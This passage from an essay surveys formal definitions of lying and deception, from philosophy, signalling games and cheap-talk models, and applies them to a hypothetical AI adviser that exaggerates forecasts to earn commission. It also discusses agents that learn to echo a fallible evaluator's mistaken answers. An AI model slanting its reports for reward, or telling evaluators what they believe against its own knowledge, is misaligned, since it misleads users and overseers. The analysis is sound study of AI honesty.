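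A mixed motive therefore doesn't cancel the intention. Under a proper scoring rule, the honest report always has the best expected accuracy score, so once the customer's confidence is fixed, no positive weight on accuracy gives the adviser a reason to exaggerate. The commission is the only reason the adviser exaggerates, and the accuracy reward limits by how much. The test gives the same result when the commission's weight is 0.25 and the exaggeration is about three points as when the weight is 0.75 and the exaggeration is thirty.

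The test also separates reports that look identical. The impatient forecaster said 0.7 because an early win would pay sooner. She would have said 0.7 even if the listener's beliefs were fixed, so she isn't deceiving anyone. The adviser with the rounding fault isn't deceiving anyone either, because an honest report would have served it better without any guarantee.

Whether the customer has the required false belief is less clear. Suppose she buys whenever the adviser's estimate is 65 per cent or more. She buys on hearing "70" and would not have bought if she had known the estimate was 60, so she believes, in the behavioral sense, that the estimate is high enough, and the adviser has deceived her. If she instead buys at anything above 50, she would have bought either way. She then has no belief, in the behavioral sense, about whether the figure is 60 or 70, so the same exaggeration isn't deception.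 This seems wrong if she repeats the figure to a friend, though repeating it could count as another decision.

### What is the honest answer if the agent is unsure?

Friedl and colleagues' best-guess definition of honesty compares an answer only with the agent's own beliefs, without mentioning the listener. An agent is honest only if all its answers pass this test in every set of circumstances it might face. Their standard for truthfulness is just as strict.

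Honesty and truthfulness provably require the same answers from an agent that is capable enough and well enough informed. The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's earlier result that an agent which performs well under every change in its environment must have learned an accurate causal model of it. If the agent's observations settle the answer to a question, a sufficiently accurate model will give the true answer a probability above one half. The agent's best guess is then always right, so its honest answer is also the truthful one.

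The theorem doesn't cover the adviser. It applies only when the evidence settles the answer, and the adviser's evidence leaves a 40 per cent chance that the product will fail. The theorem also assumes that the agent's answer doesn't change the world in ways that affect its reward, but the adviser's commission depends on the customer's confidence, which its answer can change.

Developers can reward an answer only if someone or something evaluates it, and the evaluator may be wrong. Friedl and colleagues' main result is that if the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, a fully capable agent will give the answer the evaluator believes, even when it knows that answer is wrong. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator. They also show that perfect evaluations during training don't remove the risk. Suppose an engineer correctly labels pieces of code as working or faulty,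 and an agent learns to match the labels. It may have learned to say whether code works, or to say what the engineer would think. Agents of both kinds earn full marks in training and give different answers only when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

The result applies to training that depends only on an agent's behavior and doesn't favor one capable agent over another in some other way. It might not apply to a method that examined the agent's internal workings. Random mistakes by the evaluator may also do no harm, because an agent that can't predict them may still do best by being honest. But the strict standard is hard to meet when the evaluator errs predictably, because an agent that matched the evaluator would count as dishonest even if the evaluator was wrong about only one question in a thousand.

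It is also unclear which answer is honest when the agent has a credence rather than a settled belief. Friedl and colleagues list four ways to interpret a question asked of an uncertain agent: as a request for something it believes outright, a credence, an average of the possible values, or a best guess. They choose the best guess because today's language models mostly make plain statements.

This choice has an odd consequence when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose the product is a skin cream, and the adviser gives a 40 per cent chance to a complete cure, 35 per cent to a partial one and 25 per cent to no effect. If the customer asks what will happen, the honest answer is "a complete cure", since that is the most likely outcome. But the adviser thinks this answer is 60 per cent likely to be false, and Marsili's test counts a statement as a lie if the speaker thinks it more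 likely false than true, so by that test the honest answer is a lie. If she asks instead whether the cream will cure her completely, the best guess is "no", so the honest answer depends on how the question divides up the possibilities.

If the question asks for a credence, a definition can require the report to equal it. But then an adviser with a credence of 0.602 is dishonest when it says "60 per cent". Allowing for rounding would fix this, but an allowance of five percentage points would also permit a deliberate slant of three. Adding that the error must not serve the adviser would make the definition depend on motive as well as on the report.

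### The case for a sharp line

A promise is enforceable when it sets a fixed limit, which both yes-or-no and graded rules can do. If a company says that its adviser never states what it believes to be false, everyone knows what would break that promise. "Our adviser is rarely very misleading" leaves much more to argue about because it sets no fixed limit. But a company could also promise that its figures will stay within two points of the adviser's real estimate, which is just as definite as the yes-or-no rule.

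Courts need sharp limits because they have to convict or acquit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1987 California case in which a prospective juror didn't speak or raise his hand when the court questioned the jurors. State law counted conduct as a statement if the person meant it as a substitute for words. The court treated his silence as the answer "no" and found him guilty of perjury. Philosophers dispute whether silence can be a lie, but the legal definition settled the question for that case.

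Motive is the hardest thing to check in an AI system, so *Truthful AI* by Evans, Cotton-Barratt, Finnveden and colleagues (2021) proposes judging what a system says instead of why it says it. The paper suggests that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. An evaluator can apply the standard by examining the statement and the evidence available to the system, without deciding whether the system has intentions. The standard is still partly graded, because someone has to decide what likelihood of falsehood is unacceptable.

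An all-or-nothing definition works best for plain statements. Forecasts are harder to judge. If an adviser gives a plan a 70 per cent chance of success and the plan fails, the forecast may still have been right, so an evaluator has to look at many forecasts. If the adviser says 70 per cent every time it believes 60, and its beliefs are accurate, the evaluator needs about 84 cases before the expected shortfall in successes reaches two standard errors, a common cutoff for ruling out chance. If the adviser exaggerates by only a little over three points, the evaluator needs more than 800. Even then, the evaluator couldn't tell from the record whether the adviser was slanting its figures or was honestly overconfident.

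The blogger Scott Alexander made a different argument for a narrow definition in *Against Lie Inflation* (2019). He was responding to people who wanted "lie" to cover biased and self-serving reasoning as well as conscious falsehoods. Nearly everyone reasons that way sometimes, so the wider definition would make nearly everyone a liar, and the word would no longer single out people who knowingly say false things. *Truthful AI* holds AI systems to a stricter standard than "don't lie", but avoids this problem by giving careless falsehoods a separate name.

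Alexander's argument is strongest against a wider yes-or-no definition. If "lie" covers both forged test results and wishful thinking, and has no degrees, it treats them as equally serious. A graded definition could cover both and still rank the forgery as far worse. The remaining worry would be that people notice the word "lie" and ignore the grade attached to it.

When the line is sharp, an agent can also learn how to stay just on the right side of it. Marsili holds that "Perhaps Plato will quit smoking tomorrow" is too weak to count as an assertion, so a speaker who says it while certain that Plato won't quit misleads the listener without lying. An adviser who earns a commission under a strict rule against lying could learn to say "perhaps" wherever a flat statement would break the rule.

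### How sure must a liar be?

The sharp line is hardest to draw when speakers are unsure themselves. The man who denied that his friend's cat was dead thought it 60 per cent likely that it was, so he didn't fully believe his statement was false. On a strict reading of the usual requirement that liars believe their statements to be false, he didn't lie.

Carson has considered two replacements. The demanding one requires the speaker to think the statement at least probably false, while the lenient one requires only that the speaker not believe it. Marsili's "comparative" condition lies between them. The table shows how each condition classifies a flat statement if "probably" means 75 per cent, the figure Marsili uses for illustration.

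| Speaker's credence in the statement | Believes it false | Thinks it at least probably false | Thinks it more likely false than true | Doesn't believe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | lie | lie | lie | lie |
| 0.25 | not a lie | lie | lie | lie |
| 0.4 | not a lie | not a lie | lie | lie |
| 0.5 | not a lie | not a lie | not a lie | lie |
| 0.6 | not a lie | not a lie | not a lie | unclear |

Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, objects that the demanding condition puts the boundary in a fairly arbitrary place. If 75 per cent confidence that a statement is false makes it a lie, it is hard to see why 70 or 60 per cent should not. The lenient condition is too broad. It counts anyone who has no view on whether their statement is true as a liar, including the politician who says whatever suits the moment without considering the facts. Philosophers call this "bullshit", following Harry Frankfurt,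 and many of them distinguish it from lying. The last entry in the table is unclear because it depends on how much confidence counts as belief, which is also why Carson's definition of deception did not clearly settle the adviser's case.

The comparative condition at least has a natural boundary, where the speaker starts to think the statement more likely false than true. But it implies that a speaker with a credence of 0.49 in the statement lies and one with a credence of 0.51 doesn't, although they are almost equally unsure. Marsili, in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, accepts that intuitions about such cases are weak, but thinks this supports his condition because it puts the boundary where people find it hard to decide. The verdict becomes clearer as the speaker's credence moves away from one half.

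Stokke's earlier view was that sincerity has degrees and lying doesn't, but *Lying and Insincerity* allows that lying may have fuzzy boundaries and may admit of degrees, which are separate ideas. "Adult" has a fuzzy boundary, since no one can name the day childhood ends, but a sixty-year-old isn't more of an adult than a forty-year-old. A fuzzy boundary requires only that some cases near the middle be hard to classify. If lying had degrees, clear cases could also be ranked, so a speaker who was certain that their statement was false would be telling more of a lie than one who was 90 per cent sure.

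Krauss avoids the threshold by focusing on the listener instead, requiring that a lie be expected to make the listener's belief less accurate. Marsili answers with a case adapted from the philosopher Matthew Benton. Kermit knows that there are cookies in a jar and tells Elmo that there are none, but Elmo is already certain that there are none. Elmo's belief can't become any less accurate, so under Krauss's requirement Kermit hasn't lied. He has lied under nearly every other definition, which is a good reason to base the test for lying on the speaker rather than the listener.

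The choice of threshold determines how much of a mixed motive's influence a rule against lying can detect. Suppose the adviser may answer only "yes" or "no" when the customer asks whether the product will work. It earns 1 point for a correct answer and a commission of 0.2 for saying "yes", weighted equally, so it says "yes" whenever its credence that the product will work is above 0.4. Under the comparative condition, the adviser lies when its credence is between 0.4 and 0.5, the only range in which the commission changes its answer. If its credences were spread evenly from 0 to 1, one answer in ten would be a lie. Under the demanding condition, none would be, because this adviser never says "yes" when it is 75 per cent sure that the answer is "no".

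## Can deception be measured by how far a message moves beliefs from the truth?

If a speaker believes an event has a 60 per cent chance, most yes-or-no definitions treat the claims "61 per cent" and "90 per cent" alike. The obvious way to separate them is to measure how much further from the truth each leaves the listener's beliefs. Much of the work on this idea comes from the study of animal signals. Some fireflies and butterflies evolved to mislead their predators or prey, probably without intending anything, so researchers wanted a definition that uses only probabilities and payoffs.

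### Skyrms's definition

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave an influential definition of deception in his book *Signals* (2010). Fallis and Lewis explain in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that he counts a signal as misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state of the world or raises the probability of some other state. Misinformation becomes deception if the sender sends it systematically and benefits from it while the receiver loses. To decide who gains and who loses, Skyrms compares each party's payoff with what that party would have received if the receiver had known the truth.

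He illustrates the definition with a game that has three equally likely states. Fallis and Lewis turn the game into a story about mating, in which a female is terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, and only she knows which. She sends a signal to a male, who then takes her to dry land, to the water or to the beach. The table gives the female's payoff first and the male's second.

| Female's type | Land | Water | Beach |
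|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Terrestrial and amphibious females both do best on the beach, while the male would rather take a terrestrial female to land and an amphibious one to the water. Suppose these two types send the same signal and aquatic females send a different one. A male who receives the shared signal thinks the two types are equally likely. He would get 5 on average from land or water and 8 from the beach, so he chooses the beach. Neither side can then gain by changing its strategy alone.

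By Skyrms's definition, an amphibious female who sends the shared signal deceives the male. The signal raises the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2, even though she is amphibious. Her payoff is 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, and his is 8 instead of 10. Skyrms used a modified version of the game, in which every signal is deceptive in this sense, to argue against Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible.

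### Ruling out a possibility

Fallis and Lewis object that the male has only learned something. They compare him to someone watching a street performer who has hidden a ball under one of three cups. If the watcher turns over the third cup and finds nothing, her probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). One of the two remaining cups is also empty, and the probability she assigns to the ball being there has risen, so Skyrms's definition implies that seeing the empty third cup has misled her. But she knows more than before. The male's probabilities change in exactly the same way when he learns that the female isn't aquatic.

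The scores used to pay forecasters give a more sensible result. With more than two states, the Brier penalty is the sum of the squared errors for all of them. For a yes-or-no question, this sum is twice the penalty used in the earlier sections. The log penalty is the log score with its sign reversed. In the table, the first state is the true one.

| Beliefs about the three states | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
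|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.667 | 1.10 |
| (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | 0.560 | 0.92 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.500 | 0.69 |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 0.375 | 0.69 |

Turning over the empty cup lowers both penalties. The other rows show something stranger, that two signals in a row can each be misleading by Skyrms's definition and still add up to a plain improvement. Moving from the first row of the table to the second is misleading because the probability of the second state, which is false, rises from 1/3 to 2/5. Moving from there to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), or straight back to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), is also misleading because the third state, also false, becomes more probable. Yet going from the first row to the last in one step isn't misleading, since the true state becomes more probable and both false ones become less probable.

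Fallis and Lewis keep Skyrms's general idea that deception is a misleading signal that benefits the sender, but they call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Under this definition, the shared signal misleads nobody, so Skyrms's counterexample to Kant fails. Fallis (2015) had already argued in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* that Skyrms's signals merely leave the receiver less well informed than she could have been.

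Some signals in the mating game still mislead. Suppose a terrestrial female signals "terrestrial" seven times in nine and "amphibious" the other two, an amphibious female signals "amphibious" seven times in nine and "terrestrial" the other two, and an aquatic female always signals "aquatic". A male who receives "terrestrial" assigns a probability of 7/9 to terrestrial, 2/9 to amphibious and 0 to aquatic. If the female is in fact amphibious, the probability he assigns to the truth falls from 1/3 to 2/9. The Brier penalty rises from 0.67 to 1.21 and the log penalty from 1.10 to 1.50.

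Fallis and Lewis reach the same conclusion without choosing a score. They compare the male's starting beliefs, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), with intermediate beliefs of (2/3, 1/3, 0), which also give the truth 1/3. The intermediate beliefs are no more accurate on any of the proposed measures, because putting all the remaining probability on one false state can't improve accuracy. The beliefs the male actually ends up with are less accurate than the intermediate ones, since they give the truth less probability and the false state more.

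### A predator that improves its victim's beliefs

The repair has an awkward consequence for a standard example of animal deception. Females of one firefly genus, *Photuris*, imitate the mating signal of another, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, a post by the blogger Zack Davis, gives probabilities for a fictional version. An area contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. When the mimicry is new, the prey takes a flash as proof of a mate, so the flash clearly misleads it by lowering the probability it assigns to a predator from 1/6 to 0.

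Once the prey has adapted to the mimicry, a flash rules out only the empty area, so the probability of a predator doubles from 1/6 to 1/3. If a predator is there, the flash makes the prey's beliefs more accurate by both scores, even though the predator then eats the prey. In their original paper, Fallis and Lewis accept this and call the signal at this stage sneaky but not deceptive. Their later *Animal Deception and the Content of Signals* (2021) proposes a new account of what signals mean that explains how mimicry does mislead the receiver, according to its abstract on PhilPapers.

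Changing what signals mean adds a lot to a theory that was supposed to need only probabilities. It also suggests that the problem is measuring overall accuracy. A reader of Davis's post observed that the flash also raises the probability the prey assigns to a *mate* from 1/3 to 2/3, and this increase draws the prey in.

### Who benefits, and compared with what?

Misleading signals are sometimes accidents, so Fallis and Lewis require that the sender's benefit explain why the signal keeps occurring. They think Skyrms's test of benefit doesn't ensure this. In their example, females are either terrestrial or amphibious, and the two types are equally common. An amphibious female gets 4 if the male takes her to land, 0 if he takes her to the water and 12 if he takes her to the beach, while he gets 0, 10 and 6. One of her signals makes him two-thirds confident that she is terrestrial, so he takes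 her to land. She gets 4 instead of the 0 she would get if he knew the truth, and he gets 0 instead of 10, so Skyrms's definition counts this as deception.

But another of her signals gives the male no information, and he responds to it by going to the beach, where she gets 12 points. The misleading signal gets her only 4, which is 8 fewer. In the usual evolutionary model, a signal becomes more common only if it yields more than the average of the signals sent in the same state. Here that average is 4.5, so the misleading signal would gradually disappear. Fallis and Lewis conclude that sending it may just be a mistake.

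The same test can also miss real deception. In another of their games, the females have developed only two signals. Amphibious females would get 10 if the male knew their type, but he can't learn it from either signal. They get 2 if they send their ordinary signal and 5 if they pass for terrestrial. So the misleading signal spreads, even though the sender does worse than she would if the male knew the truth. Skyrms doesn't count this as deception, but Fallis and Lewis do, because misleading is the best option she has.

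They also drop the condition that the receiver must end up worse off. People tell white lies for the listener's good, and harm to the receiver does not explain why anyone sends the signal.

Fallis and Lewis's own requirement is hard to apply in the game where females sometimes signal the wrong type. They say that an amphibious female benefits from signalling "terrestrial" because her strategy earns her 10 every time, while females who always revealed their type would earn 4.7 on average. However, the male goes to the beach after either "terrestrial" or "amphibious", so the more accurate signal would also have earned her 10. The simple shared signal, which misleads nobody, earns 10 as well. They reply that many of the game's stable outcomes contain misleading signals, but this shows only that such signals are common there, not that misleading benefits the sender. The adviser with a commission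 is a clearer case, since its benefit does explain why it exaggerates.

Two rival definitions of deception do not involve measuring accuracy. Peter Godfrey-Smith counts a use of a signal as deceptive if using it that way more often would eventually make the receiver stop responding as he does now. Gregory McWhirter counts it as deceptive if the sender departs from how the rest of the population uses the signal and gains by it. Fallis and Lewis answer both with the same game. If all the females follow the strategy, none of them departs from the common usage, so there is no deception by McWhirter's definition. There is none by Godfrey-Smith's either, because the male would still go to the beach if every amphibious female always signalled "terrestrial". Manolo Martínez had made a similar point against Godfrey-Smith in *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (2015), which presents games in which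 deceptive signals can be as frequent as one likes without undermining the transfer of information.

### Scores that disagree about whether anyone was misled

When there are two possible states and the sender knows which is the actual one, the choice of accuracy score affects only the size of a deception, because every reasonable score improves when the probability of the truth rises. With three states, the choice can also determine whether the message counts as misleading at all.

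Suppose the first state is true and a message moves the listener's beliefs from (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) to (0.42, 0.58, 0). Whether the message informed or misled her depends on which penalty is used. The log penalty falls from 0.92 to 0.87, since it depends only on the probability of the true state, which has gone up. The Brier penalty rises from 0.54 to 0.67, because she now assigns most of the probability to one false state.

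The same reader of Davis's post gave a more natural example. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west, and she asks a witness who knows where it is. She knows that two-thirds of witnesses tell the truth and the rest send people in the opposite direction. The object is in the north, but the witness lies and says "south". She gives south a probability of 2/3 and north 1/3, and walks directly away from the object. The log penalty falls from 1.39 to 1.10, because the probability of north has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, but the Brier penalty rises from 0.75 to 0.89.

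The Brier score seems to give the right result in this case, but the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities, a problem noted in the PhilPapers overview of work on misinformation. If the question is only whether the object is in the north, the seeker's probabilities move from (1/4, 3/4) to (1/3, 2/3), and the Brier penalty falls from 1.13 to 0.89. The witness's answer therefore informed her about whether the object is in the north, even though it misled her about where the object is.

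Both scores also ignore how close a falsehood is to the truth. If the right answer is 60, a person torn between 59 and 61 gets the same penalty as one torn between 40 and 80. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, suggests that a definition of deception could account for these distances when states have a natural order. Fallis and Lewis note that specialists haven't agreed on the correct measure of inaccuracy, or on whether there is only one. They think this matters little in practice because the measures usually agree.

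### Misinformation on expectation

So far the sender has known the truth. The adviser in the opening example doesn't know whether the product will work, so it can't tell which answer will bring the customer closer to the truth, only which one it expects to. A post on the web forum LessWrong, *a criteron for deception*, bases its definition on this expectation, saying that "deception is misinformation on expectation".

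The post gives two versions. One measures the gap between the speaker's beliefs and the listener's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = the sum over all states of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is the speaker's probability for a state and *q* is the listener's. The gap between their beliefs is the extra log penalty that the speaker expects *q* to incur compared with *p*, and it is zero only when the two match. A statement is deceptive if the speaker expects it to widen this gap. Since she may be unsure what the listener believes, she averages the gap over the possibilities.

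The other version measures surprise, which is the log penalty. A statement is deceptive if the speaker expects it to make the listener more surprised on learning the truth. The two versions are usually equivalent, because the quantities they measure differ only by the speaker's own uncertainty, which her statement doesn't change. They are not equivalent if she thinks the listener's beliefs will depend on the truth in a way that her own don't.

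The post's example is a patient who describes strange heart problems to a cardiologist. She expects the cardiologist to become confident of a particular diagnosis, which she has no reason to favour herself. For illustration, suppose she considers ten conditions equally likely and assumes that the cardiologist initially does too. She expects that after hearing the symptoms, the cardiologist will give 91 per cent to the right condition and 1 per cent to each of the others. The expected gap between their beliefs grows from 0 to 1.85, so she has deceived the cardiologist according to the version that measures the gap. The expected surprise falls from 2.30 to 0.09. The post therefore favours the version that measures surprise, since an honest account of one's symptoms shouldn't count as deception.

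This criterion resembles Krauss's "epistemic damage", but the post offers it as a definition of deception in general, not of lying. It applies to any system that models the world and other people's beliefs, and uses both models to choose what to show them. The post mentions AI systems that might mislead people merely because misleading statements work best. The criterion requires neither intention nor benefit, so it covers cases that Ward and colleagues' test for intention excludes. Under this criterion, the impatient forecaster, who says "70 per cent" only because an early win pays sooner, deceives a listener who starts at 60 per cent if she can foresee the effect on him. That is hard to reconcile with the usual idea of deception, since she does not care what he believes.

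### Better than silence, worse than honesty

The criterion is a yes-or-no test, but the change in expected surprise is a number, so it could also measure the degree of deception. Like Krauss's measure, it depends on the listener's starting belief. The next table assumes that a customer takes the adviser's figure at face value and would stay at 0.5 if the adviser said nothing. The reports of 0.646, 0.7 and 0.9 come from an adviser with a credence of 0.6 under different scoring rules and self-interest weights. The penalties shown are the amounts the adviser expects beyond the penalty for believing 0.6, and the Brier column uses the single-event version again.

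| Adviser's answer | Customer's credence | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.0201 |
| Honest | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerated | 0.646 | 0.0021 | 0.0045 |
| Exaggerated | 0.7 | 0.0100 | 0.0226 |
| Exaggerated | 0.9 | 0.0900 | 0.3112 |

The report of 0.646 helps the customer more than silence would, because it moves her closer to the adviser's estimate. It therefore isn't deceptive by the LessWrong criterion, even though the adviser inflated it to earn more commission. A report of 0.7 is as good as silence under the Brier score but slightly worse under the log score, for which a report of about 0.695 would match silence. A report of 0.9 is far worse than silence under either score.

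If silence is the baseline, the adviser is allowed to exaggerate more to customers who know less, and they are the ones who most need honest advice. With a customer who starts at 0.3, it can claim a probability as high as 0.9 under the Brier score, or about 0.85 under the log score, before it leaves her worse informed than silence would.

Sobel uses a different baseline. He compares the beliefs a message produces with the beliefs that another available message would have produced. A message *m* is deceptive if some other message *n* would have left the truth possible in the receiver's eyes, and

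beliefs after *m* = λ × (beliefs after *n*) + (1 − λ) × (beliefs that rule out the truth)

for some λ of at least 0 but less than 1. In other words, one could produce the effect of *m* by taking the effect of *n* and mixing in some falsehood. If the first state is true and *n* would lead to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), then a message that leads to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) is deceptive. It is an even mixture of those beliefs and certainty in the second state.

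This definition doesn't require choosing a score. When two sets of beliefs each have some advantage, as with (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and (0.42, 0.58, 0), neither is a corrupted version of the other, so neither message is deceptive compared with the other. The definition also correctly classifies the hostile witness's "south" as deceptive, even though it raised the seeker's probability for the truth. If he had said "north", she would have given north 2/3 and south 1/3, and his "south" reversed these figures.

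Sobel considered using the receiver's prior beliefs as the baseline but rejected it because he thinks it essential that a receiver who ignores the sender can't be deceived and that every sender has some way to avoid deceiving. That baseline violates both requirements when a customer is so suspicious that her belief drops from 0.5 to 0.3 whatever the adviser answers, even if it honestly answers "60 per cent". Judged against her prior beliefs, every answer deceives her, but by Sobel's definition none does, because no other answer would have left her better informed.

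The two baselines also lead to different conclusions about the mating game. If an amphibious female could identify herself and the male would believe her, Sobel counts the shared signal as deceptive because she withheld something she could have revealed. Fallis and Lewis would say that she left the male uninformed but didn't deceive him. Sobel agrees with them if she has no such signal or the male wouldn't believe it. Sobel's conclusion therefore depends on how the male would react to a signal that no female sends, which may be hard to establish.

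Sobel mainly discusses senders who know the true state, and he is unsure whether a false statement of probability should count as a lie. He would like to call it a lie when a weather forecaster with evidence for a 95 per cent chance of rain announces 5 per cent, but an observer may be unable to prove it. He suggests treating the forecaster's probability as the state of the world. For a customer who takes the adviser at its word, this brings back the all-or-nothing verdict on every figure other than 60.

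The alternative is to compare her beliefs about the product with the adviser's own credence. The adviser could have said "60 per cent", which would have brought her exactly to its own estimate, so 0.646, 0.7 and 0.9 are all deceptive. The extra penalties in the table then measure how deceptive each one is.

By this measure, however, saying nothing is also deceptive, and under the Brier score it is exactly as deceptive as saying "70 per cent". Sobel accepts that silence can deceive, since his definition gives it no special status. Few people would consider a refusal to answer as deceptive as an inflated answer, even if both leave the customer equally far from the adviser's estimate. The comparison also depends on which answers are allowed. Suppose the adviser can say only "yes" or "no", and the customer takes either answer as certain. "Yes" carries an extra Brier penalty of 0.16 and "no" one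 of 0.36. If the adviser must answer, "yes" is the best option. If it may also stay silent, which carries a penalty of 0.01, the same "yes" becomes deceptive.

Sobel separates deception from its consequences. He calls a message damaging if another message would have led the receiver to a decision that was better for her, given the truth. Suppose a customer buys a product only if the reported chance that it works is at least 65 per cent, and the product turns out not to work. The report of 0.646 deceived her without damaging her, because she didn't buy, while the report of 0.7 also damaged her, because she did. Sobel notes that the US Federal Trade Commission calls a business practice deceptive only if it has this kind of practical effect. A measure based on such harm would jump at 65 per cent, while one based on accuracy would rise smoothly.

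### Deception as a compromise

Both baselines assume that the sender's job is to inform the receiver. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, instead treats the two parties as jointly designing a channel that turns states of the world into actions. Engineers who design such channels use a measure of distortion, which is how bad it is for a given input to come out as a given output. Martínez defines a party's distortion as how far its payoff falls short of the highest one in the game, on a scale from 0 to 1. When sender and receiver have different interests, the channel must be designed around two distortion measures at once.

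In Skyrms's game, the shared signal gives the female an average distortion of 0 and the male 0.133. If the male can always tell terrestrial females from amphibious ones, the figures are 0.533 for her and 0 for him. No channel gives both of them zero. A compromise halfway between these extremes gives the female 0.267 and the male 0.067.

One way to achieve it is for the female to signal a location. A terrestrial female names the beach 70 per cent of the time and land 30 per cent. An amphibious female names the water 70 per cent of the time and the beach 30 per cent, and an aquatic female always names the water. The male does best by going wherever she says. When an amphibious female names the beach, the probability he assigns to her true type falls from 0.33 to 0.30, and she gets 10 instead of 2. The signal is deceptive by Skyrms's definition, and Martínez confirms that it also makes the male's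 beliefs less accurate under the Brier score, the log score and a third common measure. Yet an impartial designer might have chosen this arrangement because it treats both sides equally.

Martínez accepts that misleading someone for one's own benefit is important to what people mean by deception. But he objects that definitions based on one signal at a time can't be used to distinguish a fair arrangement from an exploitative one, so they don't justify talk of manipulation. He adds that the male has power too, since he can refuse to go to the beach. If the female manipulates him in the outcome that suits her best, then he also manipulates her in the outcome that suits him best.

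The male's payoffs support part of this. Without any signals he would always choose the water and earn 6.7 on average. He earns 8.7 with the shared signal, 9.3 with the compromise and 10 if he can tell the types apart. A channel that contains deceptive signals therefore leaves him better off than silence but worse off than full disclosure, so whether it harms him again depends on the baseline. The compromise isn't stable, because a terrestrial female could earn more by naming the beach every time, and Martínez acknowledges that only the two extremes are equilibria. Someone would have to enforce the fair arrangement, or the male would have to trust the females to keep to it.

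An adviser with a mixed objective also trades off two distortion measures, the customer's loss of accuracy and the commission the adviser fails to earn. In this case, however, the company chose the weights without the customer's input, and the customer may not know they exist.

In *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* (2021), a reply to Martínez, Davis agrees that parties with different interests will be strategic about what they add to a shared code and what they withhold. But he points out that a theory containing only signals, actions and payoffs does not distinguish a statement from a command. He imagines a public health agency that recommends against face masks during a shortage to save them for doctors. The recommendation looks dishonest as advice on avoiding infection, but the theory gives no grounds for objecting to it, because it is also good management of a jointly managed channel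 between states and actions. One commenter answered that the agency would lose credibility and hence influence over later decisions, a loss that a game played only once leaves out.

Davis would call an individual signal deceptive even if it belongs to a code that benefits both sides. His test is whether someone designed the message to reflect the facts that bear on a decision or to control another person's decision. He presents these as two kinds of message, but a single figure produced under a mixed objective serves both purposes. The ten points that the commission adds to the adviser's estimate are meant to influence the customer, even if the resulting estimate leaves her no worse informed than silence would have.

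## Is an exaggeration deceptive if the listener expects it?

Suppose the customer knows that, because of the commission, the adviser adds ten points to every figure. When the adviser says "70 per cent", she subtracts ten and believes 60, which is the adviser's real estimate. The false statement leaves her with an accurate belief. Sobel defines lying by the accepted meaning of the words and deception by how the audience interprets them, so under his definitions this answer can be a lie without being deceptive. No other answer would have brought her closer to the adviser's estimate. By the same definition of deception, an honest "60 per cent" would have deceived her, because she would have taken it to mean 50.

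But if the customer always subtracts ten, the adviser could add twenty. Whether it does depends on what it pays for false words.

### When words cost nothing

Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a cheap-talk game, in which messages carry no penalty and the receiver can't check them. The sender knows the state, a number equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver hears a message and chooses an action *a*. She wants to match the state, so her loss is (*a* − state)². The sender wants her to overshoot the state by the bias *b*, so its loss is (*a* − state − *b*)².

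The adviser would fit this model if the company applied the Brier penalty to the customer's final belief rather than the adviser's words. The state would be the adviser's estimate, and the action would be the customer's confidence. With a self-interest weight of 0.5 and a commission of 0.2 times the customer's confidence, the mixed objective would give the adviser a bias of 0.1.

The sender can't credibly report exact figures in this game. If the receiver believed them, the sender would add *b*. If she expected this and subtracted *b*, the sender would add 2*b* so that her estimate was still *b* too high. The sender would answer each further correction with a larger exaggeration, without limit.

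The sender can still communicate by being vague. It names only the interval that contains the state, and the receiver chooses the interval's midpoint. For this to be stable, a sender whose state lies on the boundary between two intervals must not care which one it names. Its ideal action, the boundary plus *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints, which makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, derive the largest number of intervals that fit between 0 and 1:

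*N* = −1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/*b*), rounded up

A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals. A bias of 0.12 allows two, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. The receiver chooses 0.13 if she hears "low" and 0.63 if she hears "high". A sender whose state is exactly 0.26 would like her to choose 0.38, which is equally far from 0.13 and 0.63. Once the bias reaches 0.25, only one interval remains and she learns nothing from the message.

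Nobody says anything false here, but both sides do worse than they would if the receiver knew the state exactly. With a bias of 0.12, the receiver's average squared error is 0.035, compared with zero if she knew the state and 0.083 if she heard no message. The sender's average loss is 0.050, compared with 0.014 if the receiver knew the state. The sender would therefore benefit if it could prove that its figures were honest.

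If the state is 0.3 and the sender says "high", the receiver acts as if it were 0.63. Fallis and Lewis would probably not call this misleading, because the message ruled out only states other than the real one.

### When false words carry a penalty

In the opening example, the company scores the adviser's words, so it penalizes larger exaggerations more. Suppose the customer subtracts a fixed amount from the number she hears. Each extra point the adviser reports still raises her confidence by a point, so the adviser's best exaggeration remains ten points, however much she subtracts. If she subtracts ten, neither of them has a reason to change.

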